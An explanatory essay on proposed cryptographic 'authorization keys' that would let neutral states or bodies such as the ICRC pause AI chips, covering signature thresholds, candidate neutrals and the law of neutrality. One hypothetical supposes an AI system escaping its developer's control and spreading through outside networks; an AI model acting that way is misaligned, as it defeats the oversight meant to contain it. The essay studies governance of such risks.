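# Neutral states and humanitarian organizations as holders of AI compute authorization keys

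## What would an AI compute authorization key do, and why give one to a neutral party?

Most of the computing power behind advanced AI comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Some proposals for slowing AI development in an emergency would have these chips stop running unless they regularly receive a cryptographic signature. An AI compute authorization key is the secret key used to make those signatures, and the body that keeps it is the key holder. Nobody has built such a system. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sketched one in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, with several international bodies as the signers. Depending on what the role requires, one signer might be a neutral state such as Switzerland or a neutral organization such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss body to which the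 Geneva Conventions give humanitarian tasks.

### Signatures and thresholds

A digital signature starts from two very large numbers that a computer generates as a pair. The signer keeps one, the secret key, and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the signer runs a fixed calculation on the message and the secret key and gets a string of digits. Anyone who has the message, the string and the public key can run a second calculation to check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if even one letter of the message has changed since the signing. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a string that passes the check without the secret key, no matter how many earlier signatures they have seen.

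This suits a chip lock because the chip needs only the public key, so an owner who cuts it open and reads every circuit learns nothing that would let them sign. The owner could still try to disconnect the part that checks signatures, which the hardware's designers have to guard against. The key holder has to protect the secret key from both theft and loss, since a thief who copies it can sign in the holder's name, and a holder who loses it can never sign again.

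The signed message also has to name a period, such as week 214, because a signature on "covered chips may run" would never expire. The chip then needs a reliable way to detect when that week has ended. An owner who could turn back the chip's clock could save old signatures and replay them during a pause.

When several bodies hold keys, the designers must also choose a threshold, the number of holders who must sign. A 3-of-3 scheme requires all three signatures, while a 2-of-3 scheme requires any two. The simple way to build either is to store three public keys in each chip and have the chip count valid signatures. A subtler way is to split one secret key among the holders, using an idea that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere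 on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Modern threshold-signature schemes let the holders produce a joint signature without ever assembling the secret in one place.

With *n* key holders and a threshold of *k*, the chips need *k* signatures to run, so *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop them. That is one refusal under 3-of-3 and two under 2-of-3. Any missing signature counts as a refusal, whether the holder decided to withhold it, lost the key or had a fire at the office. How often a given threshold would wrongly stop the chips, or wrongly keep them running, depends on who the holders are and who is pressuring them.

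### The soft pause

In his essay, Buterin argues for technologies that defend people without concentrating power. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that such defenses take decades to build, while superintelligent AI might be about six years off. If they are right, he would first support legal liability for harm done by AI. If liability proved too weak, he would support the chip lock. The lock is meant for a soft pause, a cut of about 90 to 99 percent in the world's available computing power for one to two years at a critical period, to give people time to prepare.

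Manufacturers would fit a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would need to have no military affiliation. The signatures would be device-independent: the signed message would carry no serial number, so each signature would be valid for every covered chip. A signature that authorized a data center in Texas would also authorize one in Inner Mongolia, and the signers would have no practical way to keep one machine on while shutting down the rest.

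Three signers who wanted to favor one country could still produce the week's signatures in private and give them to that country alone. Buterin's sketch includes an optional safeguard that would mostly prevent this. The chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. (He suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.) The favored country could then use the signatures only after they were public, when every other country could use them too.

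Researchers have proposed ideas similar to the trusted chip. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes "offline licensing", an idea from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, under which a chip needs a special license to operate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for each chip, containing a second processor that could enforce agreed rules about the chip's use. The weekly lock is cruder. It does not inspect the chip's work, so it reveals no trade or military secrets, but it also cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast.

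Cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent would require locks on chips that supply 90 to 99 percent of it, because unlocked chips would keep running. Chips already in service have no such lock, and China makes chips of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, as describing an "ocean of domestic compute" there. Nvidia was arguing against controls on its exports and had a strong incentive to overstate China's capacity. Even so, locking American chips alone would probably fall short, and any workable version needs cooperation from both China and the United States. The pause would also take up to a week to take full effect, because a chip that receives its signatures on Monday can run until the following Monday.

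Buterin thinks the scheme would do developers little harm until it was used. He also likes that it is narrow. Because the goal is 90 to 99 percent of compute rather than all of it, nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries. Having to go online every week for a signature would also discourage governments from later extending the lock to consumer devices.

He argues for regulating hardware partly because he thinks a simpler approach, regulating AI models by their training cost, has failed. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million, and developers began to shift spending from training models to running them. A limit on computing power does not depend on how developers divide their budgets. Lawmakers still propose cost thresholds,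 however. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill of July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI models throttled or shut down, and that again covers models costing $100 million or more to train.

That bill also illustrates Buterin's objection to shutdown by legal order. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that writes safety rules to exempt its own. A legal order can include exceptions for favored users, and these tend to multiply over time. With a device-independent signature, a government that wants its military's covered chips to run has to let everyone's run. This also fits his wish to limit everyone equally. Export controls, he writes, start from trust in one's own side and distrust of the other. He is equally wary of former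 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits.

I would not lean too hard on the military point.

Device independence applies only to chips that carry the lock, and a government could order unlocked chips for its armed forces. Random inspections are supposed to catch this, but they would require letting foreign inspectors into military data centers. Buterin concedes that the plan has flaws and is a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

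By late 2026, policy had got as far as tracking chips but was far from locking them. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate the country in which a chip is running. In Congress, the Chip Security Act would make companies verify that exported AI chips have not reached forbidden destinations. It was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4, 2026 to attach to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch. The text offered to the House in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also excludes chips inside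 the United States and allows requirements to vary by region and by party, which is nearly the opposite of device independence. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would come closer to an authorization key. It would require a license to operate advanced chips, and the license would be checked before a chip could connect, according to Bot Mutiny, citing *MIT Technology Review*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes tamper-proof enclosures with a supervising processor as conceptual.

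### Two jobs for a key holder

Buterin names no key holders. His essay mentions Switzerland, but as a symbol of democratic self-defense, in a passage unrelated to signatures. The idea of a neutral signer is a loose inference from his conditions. He asks for international bodies, which a state is not, and for one signer without military ties, whereas Switzerland has an army. The ICRC fits the wording better, but many civilian bodies that aren't neutral would also satisfy it.

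He also leaves open how much discretion a key holder would have. In a rule-bound role, the holder signs or withholds according to conditions fixed in advance, while in a discretionary role it judges for itself when to withhold.

In the rule-bound version, a treaty lists the grounds for withholding, such as a joint notice from certain governments or a finding by an agreed panel of experts. Each Monday, the staff confirm that no such notice has come in. Two officers then unlock the device that stores the secret key, sign that week's message, and publish the result. The work requires secure storage but little judgment. The hard part is signing on time every week, because under 3-of-3 a missed signature in Geneva would stop covered chips everywhere.

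In the discretionary version, the office produces the same signature, but only after it concludes that nothing in the world's AI laboratories calls for a stop. To judge that, it needs test results and incident reports that companies would rather keep private, and staff who can interpret them. It needs both every week, even when nothing is wrong, because an emergency would be too late to start learning about frontier AI.

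Suppose one company reports that an AI system has escaped its control and is spreading through outside networks. A second company says the report is mistaken, and governments are divided.

The rule-bound office waits for a notice from the governments. When one arrives, the staff check that it is authentic, that the senders had the authority to issue it, and that it meets the terms of the treaty. If it does, they don't sign on Monday. This is legal and clerical work, though lawyers for the losing side will soon argue that the notice is defective. If the governments never agree on a notice, the office must go on signing, even if everyone in it believes the first company.

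The discretionary office must decide for itself, without waiting for a notice. It has perhaps four days to weigh secret and contradictory evidence from companies with fortunes at stake. Withholding its signature wrongly would cut off most of the world's computing power for nothing, but the disaster could go ahead if the office signs when it shouldn't. To maintain a pause of one to two years, it must refuse to sign on 52 to 104 consecutive Mondays, with a new demand to sign before each one.

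In practice, the two roles would be less distinct, because cryptography enforces the threshold but not the treaty. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, a rule-bound holder that broke its instructions and withheld its signature would stop every covered chip, just as a discretionary holder would. The treaty can provide for penalties afterwards or a way to replace the holder, but no court order can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

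### The case for a neutral, and the doubts

A pause would affect countries differently, even though device-independent signatures treat every chip alike. It would freeze the leader's progress while the leader is ahead, so the country behind has a motive to withhold its signature and the leader has a motive to sign. A body with no frontier laboratory to protect has less reason to do either. Supporters of a neutral holder can fairly argue that its judgment, or its reading of the rules, would be less suspect than that of any party to the race.

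The other reason to give a key to a neutral party is trust. China's internet regulator has claimed that Nvidia can shut down its H20 chips remotely, though heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China* notes that there is no evidence of this so far. If an unproven switch causes that much suspicion, China would not accept a real one whose key the United States held, and the reverse is surely true. A neutral party could hold a key that neither rival would trust the other with. But it could not vouch for the chip itself, so its honest use of the key would not reassure Chinese officials who suspect that an American designer has hidden a second way to turn the hardware off.

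A civilian key holder would also address the concern that an army would want to keep the chips running. The ICRC commands no troops. The argument is weaker for a neutral state, because its defense ministry could influence the government's decision.

How much power a neutral party's key would carry depends on how many keys are required. Suppose the other two keys belong to bodies close to the United States and China. Under the 3-of-3 rule that Buterin proposes, either rival can stop the chips alone, so the neutral's key changes the outcome only when both rivals want to continue and the neutral decides, on its own judgment or under its rulebook, to halt. The scheme may exist for exactly this case, a race that neither side will leave first, but a small institution would have to oppose both great powers at once. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the neutral could not stop the chips if both rivals wanted them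 running, but it would decide the outcome in any week when they disagreed.

A neutral state or humanitarian organization may be too weak to refuse authorization. Neutral states are mostly small, and humanitarian organizations are weaker still. If a key holder cannot withstand retaliation for refusing, its approval is a formality, and the states best able to retaliate are the ones whose chips it would be stopping.

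Dependence makes this worse, because a small neutral economy trades with the powers it would have to refuse and buys much of its technology from them, while a humanitarian body needs donors and permission to work. A neutral state also has a stake of its own if its hospitals, banks and universities run on covered chips, because a device-independent signature gives it no way to spare them.

The keyholder would also need specialized skills to guard a secret key from the intelligence services of large states, and being neutral does not provide them. A keyholder with discretion would have to judge frontier AI systems as well, which few people outside the leading companies can do well. A keyholder bound by rules would mostly avoid this by leaving the judgment to somebody else, but the rivals would then have to agree on who that is.

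## Which states are neutral today, and what are they committed to?

The United States and China would have to agree on what "neutral" means before they could agree on a neutral key holder. Diplomats and journalists use the word in several senses, some of which are little help in predicting what a state would do with a key.

Any state that stays out of a war between others is neutral in that war. The United States was neutral in the Second World War until December 1941. This status starts with the war and ends when the war ends or the state joins it, so nobody can tell from it what the state will do in the next war.

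Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to stay out of all future wars, and hence out of military alliances in peacetime. The European powers recognized Switzerland's neutrality in 1815. Austria's parliament adopted neutrality by constitutional law in October 1955, as the Allied occupation ended, and other governments then recognized it. Malta wrote neutrality into its constitution in 1987, while Ireland's rests on little more than long-standing policy. Recognition by other states does not oblige a state to remain neutral. According to *How the neutrality initiative could affect Swiss policy*, from Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, Switzerland imposes neutrality on itself and may revoke it. Recognition also does not guarantee protection. Prussia and other powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty in 1839, but Germany invaded Belgium in 1914.

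Non-alignment is looser still. It is a foreign policy of joining no great-power bloc, and a government can change it without repealing anything.

A state can have a reputation for mediation without being neutral. Türkiye has hosted talks between Russia and Ukraine while belonging to NATO, the American-led military alliance. The pro-European party Volt Switzerland argues in *Neutrality initiative* that the parties to a conflict grant the mediator's role, and that a state cannot earn it through a constitutional text. The parties can also withdraw the role at any time.

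### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden stayed out of alliances throughout the Cold War. After joining the European Union in 1995, they described themselves as militarily non-aligned rather than neutral, and by 2022 no treaty required either country to remain so. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May. The Finnish parliament had backed the application by 188 votes to 8, and neither country held a referendum. Finland became a member in April 2023. Sweden joined in March 2024, later than Finland because Türkiye and Hungary were slow to approve its membership. Membership ended any claim to neutrality, since NATO members promise to defend one another.

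Finland joined NATO less than eleven months after applying, and AI chips stay in use for years. If a chip's lock had stored a Finnish public key at the factory in 2021, a NATO member would soon have held the matching private key. A treaty on authorization keys would therefore have to specify what happens when a key holder joins an alliance, and the chips would need a secure way to accept a successor's public key.

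Some candidates would find it harder to give up neutrality. Switzerland could join NATO only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (the 26 Swiss regions) approved it in a referendum. Austria would need a two-thirds majority in parliament to repeal its neutrality law. Ireland's constitution forbids joining an EU common defense, and only a referendum could change that, but the rest of Irish neutrality depends on the government of the day.

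### The candidates compared

A key holder's ties in the AI industry may matter to Beijing as much as its military ties. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Seven states, including Singapore, signed its declaration at the launch, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) from the Washington think tank ITIF. MeriTalk reported that Qatar signed in January 2026. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) reports that India followed in February, while its disputes with Washington over tariffs and energy were easing. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure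 AI Supply Chains* (2026) linked to competition with China.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, has said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues", Science Business reported. The declaration is not binding, and some signatories may simply want chips and investment, but a Chinese negotiator could still quote Helberg to challenge the neutrality of Singapore, Qatar or India. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not name Switzerland or Oman among the members in June.

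There is less evidence about these states' ties with Beijing. In February 2025, China signed a statement on AI at a summit in Paris that the United States declined to sign. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also includes Switzerland, Austria, Ireland, Malta, Singapore and India. This is weak evidence that China would trust any of them with a key, because signing a statement of principles requires very little of a state.

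| State | Legal basis | Alliance and EU ties | Sanctions practice | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Recognition by European powers in 1815; constitution since 1848 | No alliance; outside the EU; NATO's Partnership for Peace since 1996 | UN sanctions are binding; others case by case; most EU sanctions on Russia since 2022 | Refused new arms licenses for the US during the 2026 Iran war; free-trade agreement with China since 2014 |
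| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955, recognized by other states | No alliance; EU member since 1995; Partnership for Peace | Applies EU sanctions | Within Pax Silica through the EU; signed the 2025 Paris statement alongside China |
| Ireland | Government policy; constitutional bar on an EU common defense | No alliance; EU member since 1973; Partnership for Peace | Applies EU sanctions | Economy relies heavily on American companies; otherwise as Austria |
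| Malta | Constitution since 1987 | No alliance; EU member since 2004; Partnership for Peace | Applies EU sanctions | A Chinese state company bought a third of its main power utility in 2014; otherwise as Austria |
| Singapore | None; non-aligned by policy | No mutual-defense treaty; American forces use its bases | Imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, without a UN mandate | Founding signatory of Pax Silica; China is its largest trading partner |
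| Qatar | None as a neutral; its constitution favors peaceful settlement of disputes | Hosts a large American air base; US "major non-NATO ally" since 2022 | Generally follows the UN | Pax Silica since January 2026; long-term gas contracts with China |
| Oman | None; mediates by policy | Has given American forces access to bases since 1980 | Generally follows the UN | Not among the Pax Silica members named in June 2026; sells most of its crude oil to China |
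| India | None; co-founder of the Non-Aligned Movement | No mutual-defense treaty; in the Quad security grouping with the US, Japan and Australia | Rejects sanctions imposed outside the UN | Pax Silica since February 2026; deadly border clash with China in 2020 |

None of the last four has made a legal commitment to stay out of wars or alliances, and each has some security tie to the United States. India is an especially awkward choice. It has nuclear weapons, a border dispute with China, and its own AI ambitions, so it would have a direct interest in when a pause began. Oman may be the least compromised of the four on AI, though it has had an access agreement with the American military for 46 years.

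By August 2026, 35 countries had signed a separate American-led text, the AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF. The text, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, commits them to "pro-growth" regulation and to working together to expand access to computing power. It has no legal force, but it could embarrass a key holder that had signed it and later cut off 90 percent or more of that computing power.

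### What EU membership does to neutrality

Austria, Ireland and Malta remain outside military alliances, but their sanctions policies are not fully independent. EU sanctions require a unanimous decision by the member governments. The resulting regulation then applies directly in every member state, so a bank in Vienna must freeze the same Russian accounts as a bank in Warsaw. Any of the three could have vetoed the 2022 sanctions, but none did. Austria had already changed its constitution so that neutrality would not prevent it from taking part in EU economic sanctions.

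They have kept more freedom in military matters. The EU's treaty obliges members to help one another against armed attack, but it protects the particular defense policies of states such as these three. When the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine in 2022, the three states used constructive abstention, which lets a government allow a decision to pass without having to apply it. The abstaining government must still avoid any action that would impede the EU in carrying out the decision.

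That last condition could cause trouble for a key holder. Suppose Austria holds a key and the EU wants to adopt a common position that the chips should keep running through a disputed emergency. Austria can veto the position. If it abstains instead and then withholds its signature, the other members can accuse it of obstructing EU policy. Drafters could try to exempt the key from EU foreign policy in advance, but the 26 other member governments would have to accept the exemption, and 23 of them belong to NATO.

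The EU can also take sides on behalf of Austria, Ireland and Malta. In June 2026 the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission had first confirmed with the US State Department that the declaration was not legally binding and would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions. The three states therefore took on no new legal duty, but it is harder for them to present themselves as outsiders to the American bloc.

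With a device-independent signature, a key holder that leaned toward the West could favor it mainly through the timing of a pause. Sanctions allow a broader kind of bias, but I doubt that difference would reassure Beijing.

### Swiss sanctions since 2022

Switzerland is free to set its own sanctions policy, and since 2022 its decisions have usually matched the EU's. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026) distinguishes the law of neutrality, which sets a neutral state's duties in wartime, from the policy of neutrality, which covers whatever else the state does to keep its neutrality credible. Economic sanctions are a matter of policy, and Swiss policy on them has changed considerably. Switzerland joined economic sanctions under the League of Nations, stopped participating in 1938, and interpreted neutrality strictly through the Second World War and much of the Cold War.

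Under the Embargo Act of 2002, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, may adopt its main trading partners' sanctions in full, in part or not at all. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, the Council declined to adopt the EU's sanctions and acted only to stop companies from using Switzerland to evade them. In 2022 it hesitated briefly, then adopted the EU's sanctions under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. In a report later that year, the Council kept the neutrality practice it had set out in 1993, which it said left enough room to judge individual cases, according to swissfederalism.ch's *Federal Council adopts report on neutrality*.

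Switzerland now follows EU sanctions against Russia closely. In May 2026 it froze the assets of another 115 people and entities from the EU's twentieth package, but declined for the time being to list seven companies in a third country, according to the economic affairs secretariat's release, SECO's *Ukraine* (2026). In August it adopted further measures on energy, trade and finance, including a ban on exporting certain sensitive goods to Kyrgyzstan, to stop them from reaching Russia. By then the freezes covered about 2,790 people and entities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Swiss government partially implements the 20th EU sanctions package* describes the two steps as a regular pattern in which Switzerland adopts the EU's lists of names first and its broader measures later. Switzerland still makes its own decisions, as it did with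 the seven companies, but the difference would hardly matter to Russia.

Switzerland has also increased its military cooperation with the EU. According to Swissinfo, it has decided to join two EU defense projects, one on moving troops across Europe and one on cyber-defense training, and has told the EU that it is interested in a security and defense partnership, which the Swiss government considers compatible with neutrality.

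The Iran war of 2026 tested whether Switzerland would apply its neutrality rules to the United States, which was one of the belligerents. Fighting escalated on 28 February. About two weeks later, the Federal Council decided that this was a war and that the law of neutrality applied. The Social Democrats criticized the delay, while two parties on the right defended it (Marjanović, *Federal Council has made up its mind*, 2026). The Council then refused two American requests to fly over Switzerland and allowed three others (Al-Monitor, *Swiss reject two flyover requests from U.S*, 2026). On 20 March it announced that it could not authorize new arms exports to the United States while the conflict lasted. Companies could keep using existing licenses, which the government judged irrelevant to the war (Swiss Federal Council, *Iran conflict*, 2026). Switzerland did apply its rules to the United States,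 but it acted slowly and the measures had little effect on it.

### The Neutrality Initiative

The decision to sanction Russia provoked a campaign to take such choices away from the government. Its organizers were the association Pro Switzerland and figures from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, above all the former federal councillor Christoph Blocher. In April 2024 they submitted 129,806 signatures, enough to force a national vote on a new constitutional article.

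The article had four paragraphs, which Volt Switzerland gives in English. The first declared Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed". The second barred Switzerland from joining a military alliance and allowed it to cooperate with one only if Switzerland was under direct attack or someone was preparing one. The third kept Switzerland out of other states' wars and barred it from taking "non-military coercive measures against belligerent states", with exceptions for its obligations to the United Nations and for steps to prevent the evasion of other countries' sanctions. The fourth required Switzerland to use its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts and to offer to mediate.

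Much of the initiative's text described existing practice, as the Swiss Federal Council pointed out in *Neutrality initiative* (2026). The new elements were the limits on cooperation with alliances and the ban on sanctions outside the UN. Russia can veto UN sanctions as a permanent member of the Security Council, so under this text Switzerland could not have sanctioned Russia in 2022.

The third paragraph might also have applied to an authorization key. The United States was at war with Iran in March 2026. If Switzerland had withheld a signature that month, it would have shut down covered chips in a belligerent country, and a lawyer could have called that a non-military coercive measure. The counterargument would have been that a worldwide pause is not aimed at any belligerent. A Swiss key holder would have been wise to settle the question before accepting the key.

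The Swiss parliament opposed the neutrality initiative. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative*, the lower house rejected it by 128 votes to 60. The house also voted 109 to 77 against a milder article, favored by the Senate, that would have written permanent neutrality into the constitution without restricting sanctions. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected the initiative. Turnout was around 47 percent, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026).

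The government took the result as support for its approach. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis called it "not a vote against neutrality" and said Switzerland could keep deciding sanctions case by case. Most Swiss newspapers agreed, according to a press roundup in Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). *Le Temps* called the result a setback for Blocher, and Swissinfo said many voters doubted the motives of the proposal's backers. One man told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CP24's *Swiss reject tighter neutrality rules in referendum backed by right-wing populist party* (2026), that he voted no partly because he wondered whether neighboring countries would help if Russia attacked.

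During the campaign, supporters of the initiative argued that the government had moved "dangerously close" to the EU and NATO. The political scientist Wolf Linder, who backed the initiative, wrote that the government had partly squandered the credibility of Swiss neutrality abroad. The initiative's defeat does not answer that charge, because it is foreign governments that must find Swiss neutrality credible. Russia, for example, had already refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

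Surveys by the university ETH Zurich, which Volt Switzerland cites, suggest that Swiss support for neutrality is widespread but not especially strong. In January 2026, 85 percent of respondents wanted to keep it, down from 97 percent in early 2022. Only 54 percent thought it protected the country from international conflicts, and a record 43 percent thought a European defense alliance would provide more security.

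### Would a stricter neutral make a better key holder?

An advantage of strict neutrality is that rivals can predict what the neutral state will do. Before the United States and China accepted locks on their chips, each would want to know how the key holder would act in a crisis that favored the other. The best answer under current Swiss practice is that the Federal Council will weigh Switzerland's interests. It did so after Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 and reached opposite decisions. It took two weeks to settle the status of the Iran war, during which a weekly signature would have come due twice. Discretion also invites pressure, since threats are most useful against a government that is free to change its mind. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators can be harder to pressure when they are unable to make concessions. A Swiss minister who could say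 that the constitution forbade a concession would have some protection against a foreign president's threats.

One argument for flexibility is that a keyholder must be willing to stop the chips, and a state committed to avoiding coercive measures would probably keep authorizing them. If the neutral state could act only on Security Council orders, the United States and China could each veto a pause, and its key would add nothing. Rules written in advance also can't cover every AI emergency. Volt Switzerland makes a related point about wars of aggression, warning that a state that can never react may seem indifferent rather than principled to others. In 2026, the Swiss government turned away American military flights while it was copying EU sanctions on Russia, which suggests that flexibility doesn't always mean siding with the West.

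Predictability matters more than flexibility when the holder of a key must follow fixed rules, but the holder of a discretionary key must be free to act. A state with flexible neutrality could hold either kind, because it can bind itself by treaty on a single subject. Switzerland, for example, could promise to sign or withhold its signature on fixed conditions while still deciding its sanctions on Russia case by case. A state with strict neutrality in its constitution would have to amend the constitution before accepting a discretionary key that conflicted with it. The flexible state is therefore the better candidate, provided the rivals believe it will keep its promise.

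Swiss voters could complicate that promise. If 50,000 citizens requested a referendum on an important treaty, the government would have to win it before Switzerland could accept the key. Afterwards, 100,000 citizens could force a vote on giving the key back. Voters rejected an initiative of this kind in 2020, which sought to end free movement of people with the EU. Such a campaign might well begin during a pause, when Swiss banks and hospitals were short of computing power.

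## Could a state refuse to sign in wartime and remain neutral?

Switzerland can set its own sanctions policy because the law of neutrality does not cover economic sanctions. It has less freedom over military support, and if its refusal to sign shut down most of a warring country's AI chips, that country could call the refusal military support for its enemy. No treaty or court has dealt with such a case. Judging by the older rules on arms exports and telegraph cables, a neutral state could probably stop signing during a war if one signature covers every chip and the state's reasons for stopping have nothing to do with the war. Separate signatures for individual chips or owners would be much harder to defend as neutral.

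The law of neutrality applies only to wars between states. According to the FDFA, it does not apply to internal conflicts or to operations authorized by the UN Security Council. A refusal in peacetime would therefore raise few problems under that law. But a soft pause could last two years, and a war could start during it. In the Iran war of 2026, a signature due every Monday would have come due six times before the ceasefire of 8 April, which FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026) records.

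### The rules of 1907

Most of the written law comes from two conventions signed at The Hague on 18 October 1907. The one on land war, *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), has the rules closest to the case of an authorization key. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop anyone from exporting arms, or anything else useful to an army, to a country at war. Article 8 applies the same rule to belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables and radio equipment, whether the neutral state or a private company owns them. If the neutral state does restrict any of this, Article 9 provides that the restriction "must be impartially applied by it to both belligerents", and the state must hold private owners of cables and radio equipment to the same standard.

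A neutral can thus leave its cables open to both sides or close them to both, but it can't close them to one.

A neutral state's government has a stricter duty than its private companies. Article 6 of the *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". Cherry Tang's *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (2026) argues that this also applies in land war. A neutral government may not give an army at war shells from its own stores, even if local law allows private companies in the country to sell them.

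Convention V formally applies only when every belligerent has joined it, but Switzerland regards the 1907 rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

### From telegraph cables to chips

Lawyers apply these rules to computers by analogy. The book *Cyber Warfare* says that the Hague rules don't directly cover attacks on computer networks but can serve as a secondary guide. Constantine Antonopoulos, in *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, finds no dispute that the law of neutrality applies to cyber conflict. There is less agreement on the details. The Tallinn Manual, the best-known attempt to write them down, is not binding, and Antonopoulos notes that the few states whose military manuals cover cyber warfare do not generally follow it. The CCDCOE, a cyber-defense center linked to NATO, reports that views differ on what Article 8 means for networks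 in neutral countries.

*The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021), a report from ETH Zurich, warns that people can use analogies to argue for what they already wanted, and that legal categories tend to be all-or-nothing. Its example is an old dispute over whether a steamboat company should be liable under the rules for trains or for inns.

An authorization key raises the same kind of dispute. If signing is like giving access to a telegraph cable, a neutral state may sign or refuse, as long as it treats both sides alike. If signing is like supplying ammunition from government stocks, the state may not sign for a country at war.

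There is a serious case for the ammunition view. The state itself produces the signature, with no private exporter in between, and any military chips that carry the lock would stop without it. Armies also rely more and more on commercial systems. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) describes commercial AI and cloud services as increasingly integrated with military or intelligence work. According to the ETH report, most legal writers think the ban on state supply covers cyber weapons, although there is no agreed definition of them. Tang would apply the law of neutrality even to low-level help, such as support for a belligerent's cyber defenses.

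Even so, the cable is the better comparison. A device-independent signature gives a belligerent permission to run chips it already has, not weapons or information, and everyone else gets the same permission. The key holder has to act every week, while a cable just lies on the seabed, but telegraphy also needed constant human work. An operator tapped out each message on a Morse key, and other offices might have to relay it before it arrived. In most countries, including Switzerland, the network was a state monopoly. Article 8 still let a neutral carry belligerents' messages over equipment it owned. So by the standards of 1907, a neutral government's employees could do daily work that helped a foreign army, if both armies could use the service.

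The comparison with a telegram is imperfect, because a telegram only carries an order, while a chip may help choose the target. How much a signature would contribute to the fighting depends on where armies do their computing. According to an analysis in Just Security, they often do it close to the point of use, or on the weapons themselves, because sending data to a distant data center takes too long. A drone with its own small processor would probably keep working during a soft pause. The pause would be more likely to disrupt work done in large data centers, such as training new models and sifting intelligence.

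### One signature for everyone, or one for each chip

Device-independent signatures fit Article 9 well, since a key holder that refuses to sign cannot exempt one side. A convention signed in St. Petersburg in 1875, which the ETH report quotes, allowed something like a general pause for telegraphs. A government could suspend its telegraph service indefinitely, everywhere or on certain lines, if it told the other governments at once.

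If each chip or owner instead needed its own signature, both belligerents would send in lists of data centers they wanted to keep running, and every answer would help one of them. A fixed quota, say 10 percent of each side's chips, would be hard to define fairly because an old chip does far less work than a new one. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* points out that the data centers behind a country's military capabilities may be spread across neutral states. The key holder would have to decide whose quota those belonged to.

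Individual signatures would also look more like military supply. Convention V forbids a belligerent to use a radio station that it built on neutral soil before the war for purely military purposes and did not open to public messages. The neutral state must prevent such use. A signature naming one army's data center resembles that kind of station more than the public telegraph.

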